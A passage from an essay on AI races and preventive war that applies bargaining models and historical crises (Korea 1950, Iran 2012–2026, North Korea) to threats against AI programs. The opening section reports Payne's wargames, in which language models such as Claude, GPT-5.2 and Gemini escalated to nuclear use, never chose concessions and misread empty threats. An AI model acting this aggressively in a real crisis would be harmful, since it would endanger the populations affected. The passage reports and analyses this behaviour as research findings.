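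Threats seldom made the other side back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including alerts, threats and the use of nuclear weapons, to which the opponent had a chance to respond. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of them, and after only 18 percent of those at the level of tactical nuclear use or above. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly, so models de-escalated only by using less violence.

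In some games, players made the errors that can lead from a test to war. Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of one 12-turn game. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not followed through, which Claude took as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear strike and won. Claude had treated an empty threat as evidence about the next one, much as the target state draws conclusions from its rival's silence.

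Payne also built in accidents. On each turn, there was a small chance that the program would replace a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player was told it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose something short of all-out nuclear war and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. In one case, it had ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

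Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. It lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one, usually by escalating far more than its opponent expected. This could matter in an AI race, where a government might believe it has only months before its rival is out of reach. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

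Payne concludes that believable threats can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, and the game ended in seven turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the two sides also found each other highly credible, but the game lasted the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Each pairing played only one game, so the difference could easily come from the models or the scenarios.

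The 25 percent figure does not by itself show that nuclear threats made opponents less willing to back down. Showing that would require knowing how often the same opponents de-escalated after milder actions. The games also rewarded victory and always ended with a winner, whereas real leaders can settle for a draw.

There is some evidence that language models are more warlike than people. Payne cites an earlier study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis to both models and national security experts and found the models significantly more aggressive. Payne also calls his own scenarios "deliberately artificial". His results are more useful for showing how a misreading or an accident can turn into a war than for predicting how often that would happen between human leaders.

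### Whether wars start by accident

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that no wars are accidental. Governments may misjudge how long or bloody a war will be, but they choose to fight it. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg made a similar argument about present-day crises in *Wars Are Not Accidents*, a 2024 essay in *Foreign Affairs*.

This view has a good deal of historical support. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, false information led an American aircraft to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. Washington explained that it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and had the wrong location, but many people in China did not believe this. Beijing suspended military contacts and allowed angry protests outside American missions, but it did not retaliate with force, and the two countries avoided a war.

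This is a good reason to worry less about a pure mishap, such as a stray missile or a chatbot's error. It is less reassuring about a test, because each decision leading to war is deliberate. The threatening state means to bomb the data center and the target state means to hit back, but both are wrong about what they are responding to. Blainey himself argues that war usually begins when two states disagree about their relative strength, which means at least one of them is mistaken. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of a leader who deliberately starts a war because he wrongly fears for his nuclear forces.

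Restraint was also easier after the embassy bombing than it would be after a strike on an AI program, because China had no reason to think that waiting would leave it defenseless. A government might be less patient if it believed that its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage, or that its own missiles were the next target.

Even a small chance of nuclear war can be a serious objection to testing. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the test provokes a strike, a one-in-two chance that the target state then retaliates, and a one-in-five chance that the retaliation leads to nuclear war. The chance of nuclear war is then 1 in 30, or about 3 percent. If the target state would gain 60 from an unpunished program and lose 6,000 in a nuclear war, as in the earlier example, its expected loss from nuclear war alone is 200. That is more than it could gain, so it should stop.

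These probabilities are invented and, like Delaney's, depend on one another. But the calculation shows why leaders who consider only whether the other side will strike could accept a gamble they would reject if they also considered what would happen next.

### Sabotage without war

The threatening state might avoid most of this danger by using hackers instead of missiles. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant before the worm was discovered in 2010. Iran did not go to war over it. In survey experiments that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019, Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage.

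Secrecy can sometimes keep even an air strike from leading to war. When Israel bombed a nuclear reactor under construction in Syria in 2007, it did not admit doing so for more than ten years. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and neither government had to explain to its public why it was not at war. A strike on an AI company's data center would be harder to keep secret, because customers would notice within minutes that it had gone offline. Syria also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

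Sabotage is therefore the most plausible way for a threatening state to act without starting a war. It is less certain that the conflict would stop at sabotage. Root's simplest model of the AGI race ends in mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition more unstable. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising also saw widespread cyberwarfare, but losing blocs still turned to military force later.

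Small risks also accumulate. If each act of sabotage had a 2 percent chance of provoking a military response, and the risks were independent, a campaign of 20 acts would have a 33 percent chance of provoking at least one. The true risk could be lower, since states may get used to being hacked. It could also rise as the stakes grow or if an attack damages a hospital or a military network by mistake.

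Sabotage is also a poor answer to a test. If the target state mistakes the sabotage for a software bug, it may take a larger step, and if it finds the intruders, it can shut them out and continue. Either way, the threatening state may then have to choose between backing down and using missiles against a target state that is now more confident or better defended.

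## Whether doubt or distrust is the greater danger

Every route to war described so far depends on a government not knowing something, such as whether its rival would fight or what a laboratory was doing. But two governments that knew each other's resolve exactly could still go to war over AI because one distrusted the other. Suppose the target state promises to share the benefits of superintelligence and never to use it against anyone. The threatening state may think its rival's leaders are sincere and still expect them or their successors to break the promise once nobody can stop them. Proving that the threat is serious would not remove this distrust.

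This is the commitment problem, Fearon's other explanation for why states fight even though a deal would be better for both. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, though, neither can trust the other to keep a truce. People often keep promises because they will have to deal with each other again, but that gives the gunslingers no reason to keep a truce, because the one who breaks it kills the other.

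No higher authority enforces agreements between governments. A state that breaks a treaty normally risks losing trade and allies, which gives it some reason to keep its word. A state whose superintelligence made it far more powerful than any other could ignore those penalties, so its earlier promises would be less reliable than an ordinary treaty.

### A deal that cannot last

Suppose two states are dividing benefits worth 100 this year and 900 over all later years. If they fight, the war destroys a fifth of the total and the winner takes the rest. They are evenly matched this year, so each expects to get 400 on average from fighting now (half of the remaining 800). An even split without war would give each 500.

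Next year the target state will have superintelligence and would win a war 95 percent of the time. Fighting for the remaining 900 would be worth 684 to it, so it will not settle for less, and the threatening state can count on at most the other 216. Even if the target state hands over all of this year's 100, the threatening state's total is only 316.

| The threatening state's options | This year | Later years | Total |
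|---|---|---|---|
| An even split, if the target state could bind itself | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| The best offer the target state would actually keep | 100 | 216 | 316 |
| War now | | | 400 |

The threatening state therefore attacks, although both sides know all these numbers and both prefer the even split.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives the general rule that a deal fails when one side's power grows between periods by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Here, the value of war to the target state rises by 284 (from 400 to 684), while peace saves only the 200 that war would destroy. If superintelligence raised the target state's odds of winning to only 75 percent, the value of war would rise by 140, and the target state could secure peace with promises it would have no reason to break.

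In this argument, the threatening state may strike even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. According to Fearon, a declining state goes to war because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Taylor's claim is sweeping, but if it is true of even half of those wars, distrust has caused many wars without bluffing.

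### How large and sudden the shift would be

The more destructive a war would be, the more power has to shift before war makes sense. In the example, if war destroyed more than about 29 percent of the benefits, the states could reach a deal even if the target state were certain to win later. A war between nuclear powers could easily destroy more than that.

Superintelligence might weaken this protection by letting one side win a later war with few losses. If the target state could disarm its rival next year without destroying anything, it would have no reason to leave the rival any of the 900. The threatening state would then do better to attack now unless war would destroy more than 80 percent of the benefits.

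The answer therefore depends largely on whether Fearon's AGI essay, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, is right that a decisive military leap is unlikely. If the threatening state's submarines and mobile missiles remain safe, it can still refuse its rival's demands next year, so it has less reason to attack this year. By the same logic, the declining state in Fearon's older article attacks partly because it cannot commit itself to fighting later, when accepting worse terms would be easier. If it could, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would not need to fight now.

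The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. In Powell's model of preventive war, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake and both states are patient, a sudden jump of more than 25 percentage points in the rising state's chance of victory leads to war. A rise from 50 to 95 percent in one step would therefore lead to war, but the same rise in five steps of 9 points would not, because at each step the declining state would rather make another concession than fight, even though it could end up nearly helpless.

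Powell also covers disputes in which the concession itself shifts power, as when a state gives up a mountain pass. A limit on computing power would be a concession of this kind, since a state that accepted it would be weaker in the next negotiation. Again, small shifts in power need not cause war, but a large one can. Gradual AI progress is therefore safer in this respect than the sudden acceleration that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect from fully automated research.

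In these models, leaders know how much power will shift. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states instead estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than in the older models. This is somewhat reassuring, since nobody knows what superintelligence would do to the balance of power. But leaders who judged the future by the past could also miss a sudden jump and stay at peace because they had underestimated the danger.

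### When learning more leads to war

New information affects doubt and distrust differently. If doubt is the only problem, two states should become less likely to fight as they learn about each other. Powell argues that this gives an odd account of the 1930s. Britain was deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims and made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, British leaders grew more confident that they knew what he wanted, and less willing to give it to him. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's wish to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

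Powell accepts that uncertainty mattered. The British were slow to fight because they did not know what kind of opponent they faced, and they fought once they thought they knew. A government might likewise tolerate a rival's AI program while it could still believe that the rival wanted better medicines and a larger economy, then attack once its spies found convincing evidence that the rival wanted dominance.

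### When the program is hidden

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, combine the two problems. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government chooses to make, whereas earlier work on preventive war often treated a rival's rise as something that just happened, like economic growth. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and there is no war, which is roughly how Hendrycks and colleagues hope MAIM will work. If the government can invest in secret, it may try to present its rival with a fait accompli, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

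An invented example shows how this can happen when both sides reason correctly. The target state runs either an ordinary AI program or a secret dash for superintelligence. The target gains 60 if a dash succeeds and loses 60 if a strike stops it. An ordinary program is worth 0 to the target, or −40 if the threatening state bombs it by mistake. The threatening state loses 100 from a successful dash and 20 from carrying out a strike. Its spies detect 40 percent of dashes and never raise a false alarm. Both governments know all of this.

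If the threatening state attacked only when its spies found a dash, dashing would be worth 12 on average, so the target state would dash. Expecting that, the threatening state would attack even when its spies found nothing. But if it always attacked, the target state would do better not to dash, and there would be no reason to attack. The game settles only when both sides are unpredictable. The target state dashes about 29 percent of the time, and the threatening state attacks 37.5 percent of the time when its spies find nothing. In 1,000 such cases:

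| What happens | Secret dash | Ordinary program |
|---|---|---|
| Spies find a dash, and the threatening state attacks | 118 | 0 |
| Spies find nothing, but the threatening state attacks | 66 | 265 |
| No attack | 110 | 441 |

Four-fifths of the attacks made on suspicion hit a state that was doing nothing wrong. These attacks are mistaken in that the threatening state would not have made them if it had known the truth. Attacking on suspicion is still rational, because a one-in-five chance of preventing a loss of 100 just offsets the loss of 20 from attacking.

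This gets worse when the threatening state loses less by striking. If it lost 10 instead of 20, the target state would dash only about 16 percent of the time, but the number of attacks on ordinary programs would rise from 265 to 316. Debs and Monteiro similarly find that more effective preventive wars are more likely to target states that are not arming. They apply their argument to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after which American inspectors found no active nuclear weapons program. Historians still dispute how much the fear of such weapons drove the decision to invade, so Iraq shows that the mechanism is plausible, but not that it was the main cause.

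A government can also wait and keep watching. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that may be building nuclear weapons and an observer that sees its progress imperfectly. If the two have no deal, the observer waits to attack until the bomb seems imminent. It may learn of progress late and be surprised by a finished bomb. It may also suspect progress that has not happened, so suspicion can lead to a crisis and possibly a mistaken war.

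Suppose the losses are the same as before and there is a 4 percent chance each month that the rival abandons its program. Waiting a month then saves the observer 0.8 on average (4 percent of the 20 it loses by striking). If the rival finishes during that month, the observer is 80 worse off than if it had attacked. The observer should therefore wait only while the chance of the rival finishing within the month is below 1 percent (0.8 divided by 80).

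Now suppose the rival cannot finish until it makes a key discovery, after which it has a 10 percent chance of finishing in any month. The observer should attack once it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the rival has made the discovery. In nine out of ten such attacks, the rival would not have made it yet.

### What carries over from nuclear programs

AI programs resemble nuclear programs in the ways most relevant to these models. Both require heavy investment, are only partly visible to foreigners, and use equipment that also has civilian uses. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* examines past attacks on nuclear programs and serious plans to attack them. According to a summary published with that work, a good number of the targets were officially peaceful and under international safeguards, so a civilian purpose, even with inspectors present, did not always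 reassure rivals.

Unlike a nuclear program, AI development has no endpoint as clear as a working bomb, so a government that planned to wait until success was imminent would have trouble knowing when that was. If research sped up sharply, the time left to decide might also shrink from years to months. Bas and Coe report that the history of nuclear programs fits their model, contrary to earlier studies, but that history includes no race of this kind.

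States have so far bombed the nuclear programs of countries without nuclear weapons, such as Iraq, Syria and Iran. Attacking an American or Chinese AI program would have much worse consequences for the attacker, which should make attacks on suspicion rarer. The consequences of covert sabotage are less severe, so the models give more reason to expect mistaken sabotage than mistaken bombing.

According to *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012), when one side already has a new technology, war is more likely if its rival's getting it would cause a large, likely and lasting shift in power. When neither side has it, war is more likely if one has a better chance of getting it than the other. Two countries a few months apart in AI development would therefore be safer than two countries years apart, unless automated research could turn a few months into a commanding lead. If the loser could soon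 steal or copy the winner's models, the advantage would not last and would be less worth fighting over.

Sabotage, better intelligence and a greater ability to attack may discourage some states from seeking nuclear weapons but encourage others, according to *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the 2016 model. Fear of sabotage might similarly persuade one AI developer to slow down and another to speed up before it could be sabotaged.

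### Comparing the two in the laboratory

The political scientist Kai Quek compared doubt and distrust directly in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015). Quek turned the standard bargaining models into games played for money, and varied whether players faced a commitment problem and whether they had private information. In the games with a commitment problem, power shifted, and a player who accepted a deal could lose money if the opponent broke it.

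Conflict was much more common when players faced a commitment problem. When power was going to shift, adding private information made no significant difference. Abbink and colleagues also found that larger power shifts caused more preventive wars. The experimental evidence therefore suggests that distrust is the greater danger when one side is about to become much stronger.

Quek's result does not show that doubt is harmless. A real difference can be too small to reach statistical significance in one experiment. Quek also made the comparison under shifting power, where distrust may already have caused most of the fights that doubt would otherwise have caused. The players also lost only money. Quek answers that the models depend on the pattern of payoffs, which an experiment can reproduce, and do not require life-and-death stakes. That is a good defense of the experiment as a test of the models,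 but it leaves open whether presidents behave like the players.

Quek also examined Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. After the American oil embargo, Japan's leaders saw their fuel reserves shrinking and feared they would soon be too weak to resist American demands, which fits the commitment problem well. But the war is also often used as an example of doubt because, as Fearon notes, people also say Japan misjudged America's willingness to fight a long war. Both explanations could be true. Japan may have decided to fight because it was getting weaker, and accepted the gamble because it expected the Americans to settle.

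### What recent AI models assume

Several recent models predict a dangerous AI race even though neither side doubts the other's resolve. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose simultaneously between normal and accelerated development, and exactly one of them will get AGI. If being first is worth more than the added risk, both accelerate. If the risk is greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. By assumption, both countries have the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks, so neither can misjudge the other.

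In the model by Root, also from RAND, the assumed payoffs lead to mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce makes the rivalry even less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control. Root's additions do not include private information about resolve, so the model may help explain why states would sabotage each other, but not why one would test a threat it doubted.

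The bleakest of these models is in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Its "suicide region" is the set of conditions in which states deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody had. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect their decision because the model assumes that the loser of the race gets almost nothing and that waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. The paper contrasts this with Abraham and colleagues' model, in which a large enough danger makes cooperation stable. It says the results differ because Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race, while its own model covers a race already underway.

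The argument assumes that waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely. If it did, even slightly, the size of the danger would affect whether a state waits. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000 for each state and has a 10 percent chance of happening whatever either state does. Each state expects to lose 1,000 whether it hurries or waits, so the danger gives it no reason to wait. But if waiting let the rival slow down and test its system properly, the chance might fall to 9 percent. Waiting would then reduce each state's expected loss by 100, or by 1,000 if the catastrophe were ten times as bad.

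This model also leaves out doubt about resolve, but distrust is a problem for one of its remedies. The remedy is for the winner to share the prize, which gives the loser less reason to race. However, the winner would have to hand over the loser's share after gaining the power to keep it. Unless someone could enforce the bargain, the winner could break the promise, as in the two-year example.

### What a believable threat would change

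In these models, doubt can cause a war even when the balance of power is steady, while distrust can do so only if the balance would shift far and fast compared with the losses from fighting. The models therefore do not establish which danger is greater in every case. Distrust seems harder to resolve if superintelligence would bring such a shift. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would prevent one, a mistaken belief that the other side is bluffing becomes the more likely cause of war.

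The difference between doubt and distrust matters for preventing a war. If the target state can stop its program and the threatening state can see the program, a convincing signal of the threatening state's resolve may be enough. The target state sees that it would be attacked if it continued, so it stops, and the threatening state can see that it has stopped.

In the example of the hidden program, such a signal would achieve nothing, because both governments already know exactly when the other would fight. Even so, 265 of every 1,000 ordinary programs are attacked. Better detection would help much more. If the threatening state could find more than half of all dashes instead of 40 percent, its rival would no longer gain by dashing, and the threatening state would have no reason to attack on suspicion. In the two-year example, even perfect detection would not be enough, because the threatening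 state already knows what its rival is building. The target state would have to limit its future power or find a way to make its promises binding.

A test, like a signal, can remove the target state's doubt about the threat without removing the threatening state's distrust. Suppose the target state openly automates one laboratory's research, the threatening state hacks the laboratory in response, and the target state concludes that the threat was real and shuts the project down. The threatening state has still seen its rival try to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and now has more reason to wonder what is happening in the laboratories it cannot see.

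## Past crises in which a threat was doubted

No government has publicly tested a threat to strike its AI program, but governments have defied other threats they doubted. The American advance into North Korea in 1950 is the best-documented case, because historians can read what officials in Washington wrote to each other as China's warnings came in. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 more closely resemble a strike on an AI program, but the Iranian leaders' records remain closed.

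### Korea, 1950

Communist North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950 and nearly overran it. On September 15, United Nations forces under the American general Douglas MacArthur landed behind the invaders at Inchon, then drove them back toward the old border at the 38th parallel. President Harry Truman could stop there or go on and unite Korea by force. Going on would bring American troops toward the Yalu River, the border with China.

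Late on October 2 Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, gave a warning to the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. On October 5 Webb (1950), then acting secretary of state, cabled American embassies that, according to the warning, China would send troops if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. Zhou's recorded words are vaguer. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), he says that China could not stand by if the Americans crossed and would have to take charge of the matter, without saying how. Panikkar objected that the Americans might cross within 12 hours, while India would need 18 to act on his report. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' business.

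On September 27, before Zhou sent his message, Truman authorized MacArthur to cross the 38th parallel. Disbelief in the message may explain why Truman let the order stand, but it cannot explain why he gave it.

*(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) uses archival records to trace the American reaction to China's warning. Alan Kirk, the ambassador in Moscow, called the warning a "ploy". U. Alexis Johnson, a State Department official, thought it was probably a bluff, but perhaps not entirely. He suggested sending only South Korean troops north, which Zhou seemed willing to tolerate, instead of taking the "risk of calling the Chinese bluff". The department's China office wrote that the threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff".

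They did not persuade their superiors. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought it would be "sheer madness" for China to intervene. China had just come through a long civil war and had barely begun to build an air force. Many officials also saw China as an instrument of the Soviet Union, which was plainly staying out of the war. When American aircraft attacked a Soviet airfield by mistake, Moscow protested only mildly. These officials reasoned that China would fight only on Soviet orders and that the Soviets did not want a world war, so they could ignore China's warnings.

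The messenger counted against the message as well. CIA analysts thought India was biased against American policy and should not be trusted.

The CIA's *Critical Situations in the Far East* (1950), dated October 12, concluded that full-scale Chinese intervention was "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviets decided on global war. American troops had already crossed the 38th parallel. The report gave several reasons China might fight: prestige, the electric power that Manchuria drew from the Yalu, and the wish to avoid a border with a Western-style democracy. It did not list fear of an American invasion. Yet two weeks earlier, Kirk (1950) had passed on a report that Chinese leaders were convinced that if American forces entered North Korea, they would mean to carry the war into China and restore Chiang Kai-shek, who had lost the civil war.

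Acheson and others had publicly denied any such intention and assumed that Beijing would believe them. Each government therefore discounted what the other said, and China's leaders had a reason to fight that the Americans did not take into account.

On October 15 Truman asked MacArthur in person about the danger of Chinese intervention. MacArthur answered that China could get no more than 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu, and that UN forces would slaughter them. According to Korean War Online, about 80,000 Chinese soldiers crossed between October 14 and November 1 without Washington's knowledge. Some of them attacked UN forces in late October, then broke off the fighting. MacArthur still launched an offensive on November 24, expecting it to end the war by Christmas. His command believed it faced about 70,000 Chinese soldiers, but there were more than 300,000, and they drove his army out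 of North Korea.

There is strong evidence that doubt about China's threat to intervene influenced the decision to cross the 38th parallel. Truman's September order allowed MacArthur to go north only if neither China nor the Soviet Union had intervened or was "expected" to. If Washington had believed the threat, the order would have kept him south of the parallel. The evidence is weaker for the later advance. On October 9 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur to keep fighting even if Chinese troops appeared, as long as he had a "reasonable chance of success", so by then the Americans were counting on China being weak as well as reluctant to fight.

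Truman sent troops north to unite Korea, and doubt about China's threat to intervene made the risk look low. He was not trying to find out what China would do, so this was not a test in the full sense.

Officials did take the warnings into account. Ovodenko finds that five successive National Security Council papers between July 2 and August 25 went from hardly mentioning Chinese intervention to calling it a "strong" possibility. Officials grew more worried all autumn but did not change their conclusion. Tingley and Wang's students similarly moved their estimates in the right direction but not far enough.

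### Why China hid its army

China could have made its 1950 threat to enter the Korean War easier to believe. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) reports that the Americans looked for large Chinese forces crossing the Yalu, air-raid preparations in Beijing and economic mobilization, and found none of them. China had also not intervened right after the Inchon landing, when doing so made the most military sense. When its armies did march, they used mountain roads and hid by day. If an aircraft appeared, every man had to stand still, and officers could shoot anyone who moved.

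Thomas Schelling found it hard to explain why China entered the Korean War in secret. If China had entered early and conspicuously, the UN command might have been content to stop around Pyongyang, North Korea's capital, instead of fighting a second war for the rest of the country. By hiding its entry, China gained surprise but gave up any chance of deterring the advance.

Slantchev's explanation is that a strong state has two incompatible aims. It wants its rival to think it strong during bargaining, so that the rival concedes more, but to have thought it weak if war comes, so that the rival is unprepared. Suppose a strong state disputes a prize worth 100 and would bear war costs of 15. If it hides its forces, its rival presses on unprepared, and the strong state has a 70 percent chance of winning the war. Hiding is then worth 55. If it shows its forces, the rival may give way and leave it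 with 75, but a rival that fights will prepare first, which lowers the strong state's chance of winning to 50 percent and the value of war to 35. Showing its forces is better only if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to give way. If the rival could also bomb the exposed troops, lowering the strong state's chance of winning to 40 percent, that threshold would rise to 60 percent.

China was in a similar position. American aircraft controlled the sky and could have destroyed Chinese columns on the road, and Truman's army was already moving north.

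In Fearon's account, Japan also had to keep its strength secret in 1904. In Slantchev's model, a strong state may not only hide its strength but also make the modest demand that a weak state would make. China's apparent willingness to let South Korean troops cross the parallel fits this model, and it helped persuade the Americans that China's threat was not serious. So neither a mild demand nor a lack of visible preparation proves that a state is bluffing. Slantchev thinks Washington's inference was reasonable by the usual logic of crises, although it was badly wrong.

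It is less certain that China was thinking this way. Slantchev notes that some historians believe China's leaders were eager to fight, in which case they had nothing to gain from deterring the Americans. Thomas Christensen's *Worse than a Monolith* puts more weight on poor coordination within both alliances, arguing that it produced misperceptions that helped the war start and spread (summarized in Xia, Brazinsky and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 11*).

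Showing the army might not have worked either, because someone who already expects a bluff can see preparations as part of it. On September 12 James Wilkinson, the American consul general in Hong Kong, dismissed reports of troop movements in Manchuria and wrote that any Chinese soldiers there were "planted for U.S. consumption". A month later Wilkinson (1950) reported that a new public warning from Beijing had upset the gold market but had not changed the general opinion in Hong Kong that China would stay out of the war.

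American efforts to deter China also failed, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) attributes the second round of fighting to that failure. According to a telegram in U.S. State Department records (1950), an American diplomat urged an Indian official to help make Beijing understand that it would lose the free world's sympathy if it intervened. This was a small penalty for a government that feared invasion.

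### Iran, 2012 to 2026

On September 27, 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it to mark a limit on Iran's uranium enrichment. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent and bombs need about 90 percent, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time the uranium reaches 20 percent. UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for ‘red line’ for action* quotes Netanyahu as placing the line "before Iran completes the second stage" of enrichment. He expected Iran to complete that stage by the following summer at the latest.

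A government could measure its distance from this line in kilograms. According to BICOM, a pro-Israel British organization, one bomb would take about 225 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. Iran had just over 90, after turning some of its stock into reactor fuel, and international inspectors published the figure regularly. Even so, Israelis disagreed about whether Iran had crossed it. In spring 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former head of military intelligence, said Iran had crossed the line, and Netanyahu said it had not, according to The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn’t Crossed Israel’s Nuclear Red Line*.

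Netanyahu had predicted in a speech reported by the Lebanese news site Naharnet that "faced with a clear red line, Iran will back down." For some years he seemed to be right. Iran kept converting uranium to fuel and did not build up the stock he had warned about. In 2015 it accepted strict limits in an agreement with the United States and other powers. The threat may have helped, but Iran also wanted relief from sanctions and needed the fuel for a research reactor.

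Iran's restraint did not last. In 2018 Donald Trump took the United States out of the nuclear agreement, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to it. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In April 2021, days after its main enrichment plant was damaged by sabotage that it blamed on Israel, Iran started enriching uranium to 60 percent. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms at that level, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. This was far more than Netanyahu's line allowed. Israel bombed Iranian military targets in 2024 but not the enrichment plants, which could have made an Iranian leader more confident that Israel would not strike them.

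On June 13, 2025, Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its senior commanders and scientists. The United States bombed three of the sites nine days later. In February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again.

The New York Times, citing officials close to Iran's leadership, reported just after the June attack that Iran's leaders had prepared for a strike in case their talks with Washington failed. They did not expect one before the next round of talks, which was due two days after the attack, and they had dismissed reports of an imminent attack as Israeli propaganda meant to win concessions in the talks. If this is accurate, they believed that Israel might well attack but misjudged when, and they discounted the final warnings because Israel would have spread the same ones if it were bluffing. The evidence is thin, because the officials were anonymous and were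 explaining a disaster that had just happened.

On another reading, Iran's leaders took the threat seriously but doubted that giving in would make them safe. They had kept an agreement that Washington then abandoned. They had also seen Muammar Gaddafi give up Libya's weapons program in 2003 and die in 2011, after NATO's bombing helped rebels overthrow him. Even a government that is certain the threat is real has little reason to give in if it expects its enemies to attack or undermine it anyway.

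Iran's behavior after June 2025 gives this second reading some support. Nobody in Tehran could still doubt that Israel and the United States were willing to bomb. If doubt had been the main obstacle, Iran should have become much more willing to give up its program, but so far neither force nor coercive diplomacy has had that effect. This is not conclusive, because Iran's leaders may also have thought that they could survive further strikes, or that surrender would remove them from power. Doubt that an attack would come early may also have mattered in June 2025, and distrust of any settlement may have mattered afterward.

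### North Korea

North Korea developed nuclear weapons and long-range missiles despite American threats, and nobody bombed it. In 1994 the Clinton administration drew up plans to strike the reactor at Yongbyon, which could produce plutonium for bombs. A visit by former president Jimmy Carter helped bring about an agreement, and North Korea froze the reactor for about eight years. After that agreement collapsed, George W. Bush said in 2003 that the United States would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea, but North Korea tested one in 2006. In January 2017 Trump, then president-elect, wrote that a North Korean missile able to reach the United States "won't happen". North Korea tested missiles with that range later that year.

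An American strike on North Korea would have exposed Seoul to fire from thousands of artillery pieces just across the border. North Korea's leaders had good grounds for doubting that Washington would accept that. But there is little direct evidence of what they thought, and they may have believed the threats and built the bomb to protect themselves.

### How often states attack nuclear programs

According to Fuhrmann, states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. That is many more than the two or three famous raids, but the count does not show how likely a state is to carry out a threat.

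Many of the attacks on nuclear programs came in wars that had already begun for other reasons. Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, writing in Good Authority, list Allied raids on German facilities in the Second World War, strikes on Iranian facilities during the Iran-Iraq war, and strikes on Iraqi facilities in 1991. Peacetime attacks, such as Israel's raid on an Iraqi reactor in 1981, are rarer. The rate of attack also depends on whether it is measured per year or per program. If a country runs a nuclear program for 20 years and a rival bombs it once, the rate is 5 percent per year but 100 percent over the life of the program.

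States consider attacks far more often than they carry them out. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, gives the example of American leaders who considered striking China's nuclear program during the Cold War. It also warns that an attack may drive a program underground and give outsiders a false sense of security.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps compared the attacks on nuclear programs that states carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. They found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not keep states from attacking. States' decisions depended more on whether they thought the rival might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. A threatening state that really believes a rival would use its AI for conquest might therefore accept heavy losses to stop it, contrary to Wildeford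 and Delaney's expectation.

This evidence applies much less to two nuclear powers, because none of the countries in Fuhrmann's count could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The closest thing to an exception came in 1991, when Iraq fired at least one ballistic missile at Israel's reactor near Dimona, as Rodman recounts on the Times of Israel's website. Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons, but the missile missed, and Iraq, already under heavy bombardment, had less to lose than a country at peace.

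The data cover attacks made with or without warning. Israel set no public deadline before it bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981 or the Syrian one in 2007. A state that has decided to strike often prefers surprise, for the same reason that China hid its army. So some of the most determined attackers are left out of studies of threats, and a target state cannot assume that it will receive an ultimatum first.

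### Threats that nobody tests

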